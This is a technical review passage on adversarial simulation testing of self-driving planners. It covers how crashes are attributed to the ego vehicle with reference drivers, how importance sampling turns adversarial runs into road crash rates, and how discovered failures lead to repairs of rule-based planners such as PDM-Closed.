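CARS has the highest share of attributable crashes under every reference, and STRIVE has the lowest. Safe-Sim's share is based on only 29 crashes, 13 of them attributable, so its margin of error is about ±18 percentage points, but even the top of that range is far below CARS's share. The last column is strict because a single time step over the limits disqualifies a crash. If up to a tenth of the time steps may exceed the limits, Safe-Sim keeps 8 of its 13 attributable crashes and STRIVE keeps 4 of its 30, while the interception method still keeps none.

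The share of crashes counted as attributable depends heavily on the reference, and the effect differs between methods. Of the three references, CC-JP gives the lowest share for CARS and the highest for the interception method. For CARS, 73.8% of crashes are attributable under all three references and 2.2% (nine crashes) under none. A developer could use 73.8% as a cautious figure.

CARS does well because its attacks develop slowly. Xiao and colleagues class attributable crashes as easy, medium or hard by how sharply the reference had to brake. Of CARS's 362 attributable crashes, 129 were easy, 207 medium and 26 hard. For STRIVE, 22 of 30 were hard, and for the interception method, 111 of 121.

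In more than a third of CARS's attributable crashes, the planner could have avoided the collision with moderate braking. A weak ego raises the attributable share because it crashes in situations that the reference handles. As an ego improves, it should stop having these avoidable crashes first, so the share would fall towards zero against the same adversary. The 88.7% share therefore depends on both CARS and this planner, and is not an estimate of what CARS would achieve against a commercial system. Xiao and colleagues do not report the planner's crash rate in unmodified traffic, which would have shown how weak it is.

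The CARS researchers tested their own method. They chose the references and the planner, had already trained CARS against that planner, and built the interception baseline. The gap between CARS and the others is large enough that a fairer comparison would probably not reverse it, but its size is uncertain until another group repeats the test.

### Why STRIVE scores both 87% and 7%

Rempe and colleagues found that the ego could have avoided more than four-fifths of STRIVE's crashes, yet Xiao and colleagues attribute only 7.3% of STRIVE's crashes to the ego. Part of the gap comes from the two studies using different egos, and Xiao and colleagues do not report whether they applied STRIVE's own filter before counting. Most of the gap probably comes from how each study decides whether a crash was avoidable. STRIVE searches for an escape with steering allowed and the adversary's whole path known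 in advance, while the FSM used by Xiao and colleagues waits 0.75 seconds and can only brake.

Head-on crashes were the most common type that STRIVE produced in the original experiments. An ego vehicle that stops in front of an oncoming car still gets hit, so a reference driver that only brakes cannot avoid many of these crashes, though a small, early swerve could prevent them. A careful human would manage that swerve only some of the time.

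If somebody ran both tests on the same crashes, the share that a competent driver could avoid by braking or steering should lie roughly between the two results, provided the reference reacts no faster than a competent person.

### Faults that the braking test misses or misjudges

Xiao and colleagues argue that their attributable share is a lower bound on the share of crashes that some driver could have avoided. The reference is one possible driver, so any crash it avoids is avoidable. A crash it fails to avoid may still be avoidable by steering, so the true share may be higher.

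The proof assumes that the reference drives within physical limits, but the speed formula doesn't guarantee this. It subtracts the reference's braking from the ego's original speed, which may already be falling. If the ego was braking at 5 m/s² and the reference calls for 6, the replayed car slows at 11 m/s², more than most cars can manage on dry asphalt. Crashes in which the ego braked too late may therefore look more avoidable than they were. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many of their crashes were of this kind.

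The fixed adversary path also makes escape easier. CARS replans as the ego moves, but its adversary can't do so in the replay, so a reference that arrives a second later may miss it. The replay is a reasonable test of whether the ego could have survived that particular event, but it doesn't show that the reference would have survived if CARS had been able to replan.

The test misses other faults altogether. FSM brakes only if the adversary is ahead, is moving sideways towards the ego, is slower than the ego, and would reach the ego's path in time to be hit. An ego that brakes sharply for no reason and gets hit from behind is clearly at fault. But the reference starts from the ego's speed and has no cause to do anything else, so it copies the braking, the crash happens again, and the test clears the ego. Steering errors cause a similar problem, because if the ego drifts into the next lane,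 the reference drifts with it and can only brake.

Taken literally, the condition on sideways movement would stop the reference from braking even for a car that slows down straight ahead. Xiao and colleagues publish no separate rule for that case, and if their code has none either, the test misses some obvious rear-end faults.

These weaknesses grow on roads where braking is not the main way to avoid a crash. Without retraining CARS, Xiao and colleagues found that 76.4% of its crashes on Chinese motorways were attributable, but only 57.5% at a German roundabout. The other references also avoided fewer crashes at the roundabout (52.0% for CC-JP and 70.7% for RSS). Xiao and colleagues say this is because the references can only brake, which leaves them few ways out of a conflict from the side. The adversary's peak acceleration was also higher at the roundabout, averaging 3.3 m/s² compared with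 2.3 m/s² on nuScenes. Some of the additional crashes that the references failed to avoid may therefore have been truly unavoidable, and the published results cannot separate this effect from the references' limits.

CARS uses one attacker at a time, so its results don't cover two cars that together block the ego vehicle's escape. All road users in the tests are vehicles. Pedestrians can stop or turn almost instantly, so testing with them would need different motion limits and different assumptions about what a careful driver should anticipate.

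### How Waymo uses a reference driver

Developers use reference drivers too. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes simulated conflicts that another road user starts and the Waymo car must respond to. Waymo compares its system's performance with that of NIEON, a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict.

Waymo fitted NIEON's reaction time to human drivers who were watching the road, as a linear function of how long the conflict takes to build up. A shorter reaction time makes the test stricter. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 33.5 metres to stop with full braking and FSM's 0.75-second reaction time, and 37.3 metres with a one-second reaction time. If something blocks the road 35 metres ahead, the driver with the shorter reaction time stops and the other crashes, so the ego's crash counts against it only under the shorter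 reaction time.

Waymo counts collisions that cause injury as well as collisions of any kind, which catches a fault that CARS's formula cannot. If the ego hits a car at 12 m/s where the reference would have hit it at 3 m/s, the formula attributes nothing to the ego because both drives contain a collision, even though the difference in injuries could be large.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) simulates what would have happened if Waymo's safety drivers had not taken over. When another road user's recorded path overlaps with the simulated car's, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the recorded path. For example, if the Waymo car slows for a pedestrian, the driver behind brakes too. Xiao and colleagues describe only the ego and the adversary in their replay, so it is unclear what happens when the reference brakes in front of a following car.

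### What newer regulation changes

Gardner (2026) reports in *UN automated driving regulation* that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules consist of UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 and cover Levels 3 to 5, which includes cars with no driver. The standard is still a competent and careful human driver, but it now applies to all the driving such a system does, not just lane keeping.

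The rules are not yet binding. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation 185, which takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to write into their own law.

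In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail criteria than on monitoring after launch and the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The session report appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

The competent and careful driver thus becomes a general comparison that each manufacturer must define and defend. A proposed amendment to the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, would let manufacturers use reference drivers, behaviour-based methods or a combination, without presuming that any is better. If that wording survives, a crash attributable under FSM will be evidence in a safety case and not an automatic failure. A company that used FSM to judge a driverless taxi at a roundabout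 would also have to explain why a model written for lane keeping is the right comparison.

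## How often a discovered event would occur on the road

The engineer who builds an adversary also sets how often it attacks. If the adversary cuts in front of the ego in every run and the ego crashes in 33% of them, that 33% measures how the ego copes with the cut-in. It is not a crash rate for the road, because it doesn't account for how often real drivers cut in like that. To get crashes per run or per mile, the engineer has to multiply it by how often such cut-ins occur in real traffic.

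### Weighting each crash by its natural probability

Let x stand for everything the surrounding traffic does in one run, and let p(x) be the probability of x in ordinary driving. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the crash rate μ as the average, under p, of an indicator I(x) that equals 1 if the ego crashes and 0 otherwise. Simulating ordinary traffic and counting crashes estimates μ directly, but slowly, because crashes are rare. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, draws the runs from a different distribution q, here the adversary's, and gives each run a weight:

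$$\mu = \sum_x I(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \quad x_i \sim q$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals μ on average over many repetitions, if q(x) is above zero for every natural run in which the ego could crash. The engineer must also be able to calculate both probabilities. CAT always plays its highest-scoring path, so every other path has a probability of zero. No weighting can therefore turn its attack success rates into crash rates.

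When the traffic makes a new choice at each time step, the weight of a run is the product of p/q over all the choices. The ego's choices have the same probability under p and q, so they cancel, and the ego can remain a black box.

Suppose that a hard cut-in occurs in 1 of 10,000 natural runs and that an adversary produces it in half of 1,000 test runs. Each run with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A reactive ego crashes in 50 of the 500 cut-ins and gets through everything else safely. The estimate is

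$$\hat\mu = \frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 0.00001$$

or 1 crash in 100,000 runs. The raw count, 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, is 5,000 times higher. To estimate the rate as precisely by simulating ordinary traffic, the engineer would need about 5.3 million runs.

A replayed ego crashes in all 500 cut-ins, so the same calculation gives 1 crash in 10,000 runs, which is ten times too high. That figure is the natural frequency of the cut-in. The weights correct for how often the cut-in happens, but not for the replayed ego's failure to brake.

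A weighted crash rate includes crashes that no driver could have avoided. Summing the weights over only the attributable crashes would exclude them. Xiao and colleagues report the attributable share of their crashes without such weights.

### Changing a few manoeuvres in natural traffic

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this to continuous motorway driving. They first modelled natural traffic using recordings of ordinary drivers from two Michigan programmes. At each one-second step, every background vehicle picks one of 33 manoeuvres, which are a lane change to the left or right and 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². The probability of each manoeuvre is how often recorded drivers in similar positions chose it.

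The adversary leaves most of this traffic alone. For each possible manoeuvre u of a nearby vehicle in situation s, it multiplies the natural probability p(u|s) by an estimate of the chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the ego. Feng and colleagues call the product V the manoeuvre's criticality. If any vehicle's total criticality C is above a threshold, the vehicle with the highest total becomes the attacker for that step, and draws its manoeuvre from

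$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\,p(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u \mid s)}{C(s)}$$

When ε is above zero, every manoeuvre that is possible in natural traffic stays possible under the adversary, as an unbiased estimate requires. The weight for each altered step is also at most 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, a manoeuvre that the adversary rates as harmless has a weight of 2, and a very dangerous one has a weight far below 1.

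The real ego's software is unknown, so a surrogate based on IDM and MOBIL stands in for it to estimate how likely each manoeuvre is to lead to a crash. If the surrogate mispredicts the ego's behaviour, some crashes will follow manoeuvres it scored as harmless, and those crashes will carry large weights. The estimated crash rate then becomes noisier but stays right on average.

Changing only a few manoeuvres limits the variance of a run's weight, which is the product of one ratio for each altered manoeuvre. If the adversary altered eight vehicles at each of ten steps, the weight would be a product of 80 ratios, and its variance would grow exponentially with that number. In the tests, the adversary altered about 6.5 manoeuvres per mile for one ego and 5.4 for the other, under 2% of the manoeuvres made by nearby vehicles. Altering few manoeuvres also suits road crashes, most of which involve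 few vehicles. Feng and colleagues cite federal data showing that crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of deaths in American traffic crashes in 2018.

The study tested two egos in 400-metre runs, one built from IDM and MOBIL and the other trained by reinforcement learning. The learned ego crashed in 4.6% of runs, or once every 5.4 miles. After weighting, its crash rate was one per 1.54 million miles. The weighted rates for each of five crash types matched those from plain simulation within the margin of error.

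### Training only on critical moments

A neural network should be able to find better attack probabilities than a fixed formula, but the rarity problem makes it hard to train. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) solves this by dropping uncritical states from training and linking each critical state directly to the next. A state is uncritical if no manoeuvre available to the background vehicles would change the expected outcome, here the ego vehicle's chance of crashing soon. The result of a run therefore passes back only through moments when the traffic's choices mattered.

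Dropping these states leaves the average gradient unchanged. If every action a in state s has the same expected outcome v(s), the state's contribution to the gradient of the policy π is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,v(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

In practice, the researchers approximate the set of critical states with a measure of whether the ego could crash within about one second. The proof holds only if that measure includes every critical state. Missing one would make the trained adversary less efficient but would not bias the crash rate, because the test itself runs every drive in full and weights it.

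In a first experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the ego vehicle and was trained only to cause crashes. It learned to raise the crash rate when uncritical states were skipped, which removed 99.3% of the time steps. The same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

For the crash-rate estimate, the network controls only the probability that the most threatening vehicle carries out its dangerous manoeuvre. Its reward comes from the variance of the estimate:

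$$r(x) = -\,I(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x)$$

$W_\pi$ is the run's weight under the adversary being trained, and $W_b$ is its weight under the policy that collects the training runs. A run without a crash earns 0, and a crash earns a more negative reward when its weights are large. An adversary that collects its own training runs can therefore improve its reward by avoiding crashes with large weights. When the researchers trained one this way, it underestimated the ego's crash rate, so they collected the runs with a fixed policy that attempts the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

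In the basic simulation of a two-lane motorway, the ego vehicle crashed in 1 of about 310 runs with the adversary, compared with 1 in 6.3 million in plain simulation. The weighted estimate matched the plain-simulation rate. The estimate was also accurate when the researchers tested a second driving model against the same adversary without retraining it.

### A real car among virtual ones

The team then tested a Lincoln MKZ hybrid, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan, a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and the streets and roundabouts of Mcity. The car drove on a physical road while a simulator moved virtual vehicles around it and sent their positions to the car by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds.

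The table gives the number of runs needed to narrow the 90% confidence interval to 30% on either side of the estimate. In the basic 2023 simulation, plain testing needed about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs with the adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rule-based ego, 400 m | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| 2021, learned ego, 400 m | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |
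| 2023, two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 |
| 2023, three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 |
| 2023, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,400 |
| 2023, real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| 2023, real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The two track results, which look a hundred times better than the rest, come from simpler traffic. Feng and colleagues judged that even 10,000 laps would be too many for a university group, so on the tracks they replaced the data-based traffic model with randomised versions of IDM and MOBIL. The resulting crash rates describe the car in that artificial traffic. The software also received the virtual vehicles' positions directly, so the track tests did not cover perception.

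The speed-ups count only test runs, not the drives that trained the adversary, and they are noisy. When the 2021 team repeated the learned ego's test ten times at each of three values of ε, the average number of runs needed ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, far fewer than the 23,200 in the table. Part of the variation may come from stopping each test as soon as the interval looks narrow enough, which can happen before a rare crash with a large weight has appeared.

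### Choosing test cases from recorded driving

A regulator may prefer a short, fixed list of tests to an adversary that attacks every ego vehicle differently. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects 118 cases from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people's driving. The pool contains 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 crashes, each 15 seconds long and described by 48 numbers such as speed, acceleration and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

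The selection first spreads the cases widely, so that unusual situations are included. It then gives each case j a positive weight $\lambda_j$, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted cases resemble the whole pool. The estimated crash rate is

$$\text{rate} = \Gamma_1\Gamma_2\,\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j I_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j d_j}$$

where $I_j$ is 1 if the system crashes in case j and $d_j$ is the distance driven. $\Gamma_1$ corrects for the pool's surplus of crashes, and $\Gamma_2$ for the recorded segments that the researchers filtered out. Dividing by the human crash rate in SHRP2 gives a score that Qian and colleagues call Scaling Risk.

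These weights make 118 cases resemble the pool on 48 measurements. Because they are not ratios of p to q, the guarantee of importance sampling does not apply to them. A system that fails one case counts as failing in a share of all driving, whether or not it would crash in the similar situations that the case represents.

As a check, Qian and colleagues scored the human drivers themselves, which should give a value near 1. They got 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. Because the same drivers supply both the cases and the benchmark, this mostly confirms that the arithmetic is consistent. The estimate is also imprecise with only 118 cases, as the upper end of the interval is about seven times the lower end.

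Qian and colleagues calculated scores for two hypothetical driving systems, each failing five cases, rather than testing a real one. One scored 0.0001 because its failures had tiny weights, and the other scored 13.9. The second score, about 14 times the human rate, is hard to accept. Three of that system's failed cases have weights above 0.02, so together they represent more than 6% of the pool. A car that crashed in 6% of ordinary 15-second segments would crash about every four minutes, which is far more than 14 times as often as a human driver. The formula gives a lower figure because $\Gamma_1$ scales down every failure, although only recorded crashes are overrepresented in the pool. The score may work for systems that fail where humans crashed, but it badly understates failures in ordinary driving.

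### When the traffic model is wrong

Importance sampling is unbiased only with respect to p, the model of natural traffic. In the cut-in example, if the event's probability were 1 in 20,000 runs under the model but 1 in 10,000 on the road, the estimate would be half the true rate. More test runs would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

Small errors in a model's probabilities also compound. If a crash needs five manoeuvres in a row and the model underestimates the probability of each by 20%, the estimated crash rate is 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the true rate.

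The 2021 traffic model draws each manoeuvre afresh from the vehicles' current positions and speeds, so it does not represent distraction that lasts from one step to the next. If a driver fails to react in 1% of one-second steps and the draws are independent, the probability of missing three steps in a row is one in a million. But a driver looking at a phone who misses one step might have a 50% chance of missing each of the next two, which would raise that probability to 1 in 400. A crash that depends on three missed seconds would then be 2,500 times as common as the model predicts.

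Feng and colleagues checked their model by simulating about 20,000 kilometres of driving and comparing speeds and gaps with the recordings. The match was close, but they report that human drivers on motorways average about 770,000 kilometres between crashes. A 20,000-kilometre simulation can therefore confirm that the model reproduces ordinary driving, but it provides little evidence about how crashes begin.

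*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that a model fitted to ordinary driving may produce dangerous events at the wrong rate. It gives each type of human error a base probability, then scales these probabilities so that the simulated mix of crash types better matches real crash data. The scaling assumes that if drivers make an error twice as often, it causes twice as many crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses crash data earlier in the process, retrieving real crashes that fit the current scene and using them to guide the simulated vehicles.

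An engineer can also measure how much the limited driving data contributes to the uncertainty. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) does this with the bootstrap, which draws many new data sets at random from the original one. Each new data set gives a slightly different traffic model. Instead of simulating again, the method uses importance weights a second time, reweighting the existing runs by the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old one's. If the resulting crash rates vary widely, there is too little data. The method cannot detect an error that all the data sets share, such as a traffic model that leaves out lasting driver distraction.

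### Crashes that the adversary never produces

In the cut-in example, the other 500 runs contain ordinary traffic. Suppose the ego also crashes in 1 of 50,000 ordinary runs for a reason unrelated to cut-ins, which brings its true crash rate to 3 in 100,000. In about 99% of tests, none of the 500 runs contains this second kind of crash, and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate, with a misleadingly small error margin. In the other 1%, a single such crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 500. These rare high estimates make the method correct on average, even though almost every test greatly underestimates the crash rate.

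Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that underestimating the failure rate in this way is dangerous and extremely hard to detect. An earlier method with a guarantee of correctness gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, which can be far above the true value. Their own method trains a neural network to choose the sampling distribution q. It needs 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%, and its estimate is closer to the true rate than the upper bound is.

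Increasing ε or adding runs in ordinary traffic makes a test more likely to include a crash that the adversary does not target. Neither can reveal a crash that the traffic model cannot produce. The 2021 model covers dry motorways in daylight, and its vehicles never brake harder than 4 m/s². If an ego vehicle crashes only when the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², the estimate will omit those crashes however many runs the engineer simulates.

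## Finding and correcting faults in rule-based driving systems

Engineers write the manoeuvres, thresholds and formulas of a rule-based driving system by hand. When an adversary makes such a system crash, an engineer can often find the rule or number responsible and change it. The change may fix the fault or move it elsewhere.

### How hand-written rules fail

PDM-Closed, a much stronger planner than the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), is built on top of that car-following formula. PDM-Closed won the 2023 planning challenge on nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a simulator that scores each drive from 0 to 100. At every time step, PDM-Closed does the following:

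1. It generates 15 candidate plans along the centre line of its route. Each is an IDM drive with its own target speed and sideways offset from the line.
2. It forecasts the other road users by assuming that they keep their current velocity.
3. It simulates each plan against that forecast, scores the results and drives the best plan.

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, write the score as

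$$J = C_{\text{col}}\,C_{\text{area}}\,C_{\text{prog}}\sum_k w_k C_k$$

The three multipliers fall when a plan hits something, leaves the road or barely moves. The sum, weighted by $w_k$, rewards a safe time to collision, progress, correct speed and direction, and comfort. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that this function closely resembles nuPlan's metric. This similarity probably helps PDM-Closed score 92 on Val14, a set of ordinary nuPlan scenes.

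Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) looked for the limits of rule-based planners in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* They created InterPlan by adding parked cars, traffic cones, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers or new destinations to 80 nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed scored 42 on InterPlan.

Many of PDM-Closed's failures occurred because it can choose only from a fixed set of manoeuvres. It can shift sideways within its lane, so it scored 74 where it only had to edge around a parked vehicle, but it scored 9 where it had to overtake through the oncoming lane and 0 at accident sites. In the 30 scenes that required a lane change, it never reached the required lane. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) explains that when every candidate plan breaks a rule, the planner brakes and stays where it is.

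Other failures occurred because PDM-Closed reacted too late. It evaluates its plans over only two seconds. At 15 m/s, the car travels 30 metres in that time, so it must brake immediately at 3.75 m/s² to stop within that distance. In the jaywalker scenes, PDM-Closed scored 48 and plain IDM scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues found two scenes in which a collision was already unavoidable once the pedestrian came within the two-second window. In a third, PDM-Closed swerved past the pedestrians at speed instead of waiting for them.

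IDM has a different weakness in that it responds only to the vehicle it treats as its leader. In nuPlan's version, a car in the next lane can't be the leader until it enters the ego's lane, even where the two lanes are about to merge. A car that is 0.75 metres from the lane line and drifting towards it at 0.5 m/s takes 1.5 seconds to reach it. An ego travelling 5 m/s faster gets 7.5 metres closer in that time without responding to the car.

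In the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the choice of leader, the vehicle the ego follows, can matter as much as the car-following formula. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025), the IDM ego treats the attacker as its leader and often brakes early, so it has fewer collisions.

An attacker can also exploit PDM-Closed's forecasting rule. PDM-Closed predicts that a car with zero velocity will stay still, even if it is about to pull out. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) replaces this forecast with ten samples from a neural network, eight of them adversarial, and scores each plan by its expected cost. The planner is therefore no longer purely rule-based.

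### Wachi's search for failures

*Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) was an early work on training adversaries specifically to expose faults in hand-written driving rules. The ego vehicle follows a path a human demonstrated and moves away from the nearest car when that car comes too close. It shares a two-lane, one-way coastal road with one or two adversary cars, whose driving is learned, in Microsoft's AirSim driving simulator. The ego vehicle fails if it has an accident or arrives very late.

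An adversary that cares only about causing failures simply rams the ego. Wachi therefore gave each adversary i a total reward of

$$r_i = \hat r_i + \alpha\,\bar r_i$$

where $\hat r_i$ rewards it for keeping to the middle of the road and arriving quickly, $\bar r_i$ rewards it for the ego's failure, and α sets the balance.

Because the failure reward arrives only at the end of a drive, Wachi spread it over the whole drive, giving more to the moments when the adversary was close to the ego vehicle. To find out which adversaries had contributed to the failure, he reran the failed drive with one adversary at a time, then with pairs. He also stored failed and successful drives separately so that the network would train on enough of the rare failures.

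The table shows failures in 1,000 test drives with one adversary.

| Adversary | Ego fails | Adversary itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drives normally | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded only for the ego's failure | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with the failure reward spread over the drive | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| The same, with reruns to identify the culprit | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| Full method, with separate storage | 78.1% | 2.8% |

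With only one adversary, there are no others to rule out, yet adding the reruns raised the ego's failure rate by 23 points. Some of the differences between versions may therefore come from variation between training runs. The adversary's low failure rate is only a rough sign of natural driving, since a car can drive strangely without hitting anything.

In one drive, the adversary made the ego vehicle hit a rock without hitting anything itself. A rule that moves the ego away from the nearest car could cause such a crash if it ignores the edge of the road. Wachi did not trace the crash to a rule or report a repair. The reruns would help an engineer trace the cause, because they show which vehicles must be present for the crash to happen.

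### From a crash to a changed rule

An engineer can turn a set of discovered crashes into repairs in four steps:

1. Group the crashes by type. Rempe and colleagues recorded where the adversary was and which way it was heading, relative to the ego, at the moment of impact. A standard clustering algorithm then formed ten groups, which the researchers labelled by eye, with names such as "Head On" and "Behind".
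2. Trace each group to a rule, a parameter or a missing manoeuvre.
3. Make the change.
4. Rerun the stored attacks, search for new ones, and rerun ordinary scenes.

A repaired planner needs a new search for attacks because it may escape a stored attack merely by arriving at a different moment. It also needs tests in ordinary scenes because a repair can make everyday driving worse. Good results in ordinary scenes do not guarantee good results under attack. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) tested two learned planners in 25 scenes with cut-ins and braking, and the planner that was better in ordinary scenes lost more of its score under attack.

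Some bad scores have nothing to do with the planner's rules. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60:

| Cause of the low score | Scenes |
|---|---|
| The scene started the ego off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in the recording | 7 |
| Simulated traffic drove dangerously, for example through a red light | 8 |
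| The planner made a basic error, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| A replayed pedestrian collided with the ego | 6 |
| The ego collided with an IDM car at a merge | 4 |

Only the 13 basic errors, a quarter of the total, are clearly faults in the planner. An engineer who changed the rules in response to all 51 scenes would mostly be fitting the planner to simulator errors.

### Tuning a planner on STRIVE's attacks

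Rempe and colleagues applied most of this procedure to the crashes they found. Their attack search, STRIVE, targeted a replayed ego and a rule-based planner they wrote. They started with 1,200 eight-second sequences and dropped those unlikely to produce a useful collision, which left fewer than 500. The attacks hit the replayed ego in 43.7% of these scenes and the rule-based planner in 27.4%. Without an attack, the planner crashed in 1.2% of the corresponding scenes.

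The planner uses a map of connected lanes to predict how other vehicles will move and to generate its own candidate paths. Five times a second, it picks the path that covers the most distance with a low estimated probability of collision. Both the planner and the replayed ego had many head-on crashes, probably because the replayed ego never reacts and the planner cannot change lanes. Cars that cut in hit the replayed ego much more often than they hit the planner, which could brake.

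To tune the planner, the researchers tried combinations of settings, such as its maximum speed and acceleration, and kept the combination with the fewest collisions. They tuned it first on ordinary scenes, then on ordinary and attack scenes together. The table gives results on held-out scenes.

| Planner | Crashes in ordinary scenes | Crashes in attack scenes | Mean impact speed in attack scenes |
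|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.48 m/s |
| Tuned on both | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.88 m/s |
| Two sets of settings, learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.86 m/s |
| Two sets of settings, perfect switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.40 m/s |

Tuning the planner on both ordinary and adversarial scenes prevented some crashes under attack, but made it accelerate harder and crash more often in ordinary traffic. The remaining crashes under attack also happened at higher speeds. Rempe and colleagues concluded that one set of settings could not serve both situations, so they added a second set for dangerous moments and trained a small classifier to choose between the two based on the last two seconds of traffic. This returned the crash rate in ordinary traffic to its earlier level and kept most of the improvement under attack.

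The perfect switch, which changes the planner's settings two seconds before the expected crash, did no better than the learned switch. The remaining crashes therefore come from the planner's limited abilities, not from poor timing of the switch. In most head-on, rear-end and front-right attacks, the planner crashed with every setting the researchers tried. The attacks showed that the planner could not change lanes, a fault that tuning its settings could not correct.

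The gains are also uncertain. The three crash rates in attack scenes match 24, 18 and 19 crashes out of 35, so the held-out set may have been that small. If the learned switch prevented five crashes and caused none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16. All four planners faced the same attack scenes, so the table does not show how many crashes a new search against the tuned planner would find.

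### Giving PDM-Closed more manoeuvres

Ghosh and colleagues made the kind of repair that tuning cannot make. Their planner, RAD, keeps PDM-Closed's basic method and changes five things:

- PDM-Closed chooses its possible paths once, at the start of the drive. RAD searches the map again at every time step, so it can recover after leaving its route.
- It adds the centre lines of neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, which allows it to change lanes and overtake.
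- It adds typical paths from recorded drives to the candidates, such as swerves around an obstacle.
- It adds a term to the score for the straight-line distance to the destination.
- When something blocks the way, it reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or outside the normal driving area.

The first three changes together raised the score on nuPlan development scenes from 92.75 to 94.51, and the last two raised the score on InterPlan development scenes from 84.31 to 92.99. On the full InterPlan benchmark, RAD scored 72 and PDM-Closed scored 42.

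The effect on ordinary driving is less clear. RAD scored 92.31 on Val14, but the paper reports two scores for PDM-Closed on the same set, 92.12 and 93.20. Ghosh and colleagues describe RAD as an improvement, which is true only against the lower score.

### Rule-based and learned planners on recent tests

nuPlan's reactive tests move the surrounding vehicles by IDM and replay the pedestrians. Test14-Hard is a difficult subset of nuPlan scenes. SemanticPlan, which Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, has more than 230 scenes in which language models direct some of the road users. Pedestrians may dash across the road to catch a bus, for example. The table converts SemanticPlan's overall scores for collision-prone scenes, published out of 1, to the scale of 100 that the other tests use.

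| Planner | Type | Test14-Hard | InterPlan | SemanticPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 31 | 40.9 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 42 | 64.4 |
| RAD | Rules | 80.53 | 72 | – |
| PlanTF | Learned | 61.61 | 32 | 38.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 69.22 | 25 | 37.3 |
| LAD | Learned, with a language model | 70.77 | 40 | – |

PDM-Closed beat every purely learned planner in the table on all the tests they share. On SemanticPlan, Diffusion Planner made more progress than PDM-Closed (93.5 against 85.5) but had a far lower safety score (42.5 against 76.7). Combining rule-based and learned planning helped a little. PDM Hybrid, which adds a learned component to PDM-Closed, had the best overall SemanticPlan score (65.1), and a combination of RAD and LAD reached 74 on InterPlan.

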